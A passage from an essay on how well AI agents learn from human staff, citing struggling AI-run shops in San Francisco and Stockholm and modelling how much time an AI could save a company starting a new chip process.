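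The staff at a San Francisco shop run by an AI called Luna make up for what it cannot see. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks the clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes Carson telling IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager.

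Neither business makes money. The shop had $60,000 left by September. In November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as customers spent (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Profit is a poor measure of whether an AI can learn from its staff, since plenty of human-run cafés fail too. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weaker than the best models of late 2026, and better models or record-keeping may fix much of this. Still, neither agent has had to learn anything as difficult as a chip process from its employees.

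### A chip project with 50 recruits

Suppose a well-funded company wants to make chips by a process that is new to it. It can buy all the machines, and it lawfully hires 50 engineers who between them have worked on every part of such a process. In one version, managers run the project in the usual way. In the other, an AI helps find the recruits, interviews them, drafts the process recipe and analyses the tests. The durations below are assumptions, except for the two to three months a wafer takes to go through a factory, which is a real figure.

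The AI's advantage is clearest in the interviews. If each of the 50 recruits has 100 hours of useful things to explain, the interviews will take 5,000 hours in total. Ten human interviewers working 25 hours a week would need 20 weeks. The AI can interview all 50 recruits at the same time and, at the same 25 hours a week, finish in four. It can also compare the answers of every pair of recruits (50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs) and go back to ask about contradictions.

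The test rounds come next. In each one, a wafer spends two and a half months in the factory, and engineers then take half a month to work out what went wrong. The AI cuts that analysis to about three days. The managers need 12 rounds, while the AI needs eight because it starts with a better recipe and learns more from each test.

| Stage | Managers alone (months) | With the AI (months) |
|---|---|---|
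| Finding and hiring the recruits | 6 | 3 |
| Interviews and first recipe | 5 | 1 |
| Building and equipping the factory | 18 | 18 |
| Test rounds | 36 | 21 |
| Customers' own testing and approval | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 71 | 49 |

The AI saves 22 months, or 31 percent, but only four of those months come from the fast interviews. If the company could order its machines before it had a recipe, it could hold the interviews during construction, and speeding them up would save no time.

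Nearly half of the saving, about 10 months, comes from the least certain assumption, that the AI would need four fewer test rounds. If it needed all 12 rounds, the project would take about 59 months and the saving would fall to 17 percent. Even if the first recipe worked perfectly, the project would take about 31 months, because the company would still have to build the factory, run a wafer through it and satisfy its customers.

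A company that already had a suitable factory, as Samsung and SMIC did, would skip the 18 months of construction. The AI would then cut the project from 53 months to 31, or by 42 percent. Other delays could apply with or without the AI. A project that needed someone bound by a non-compete agreement, as Liang was after leaving TSMC, would wait just as long. If the process required EUV machines and nobody would sell them to the company, the project couldn't finish either way until someone had learned to build one.
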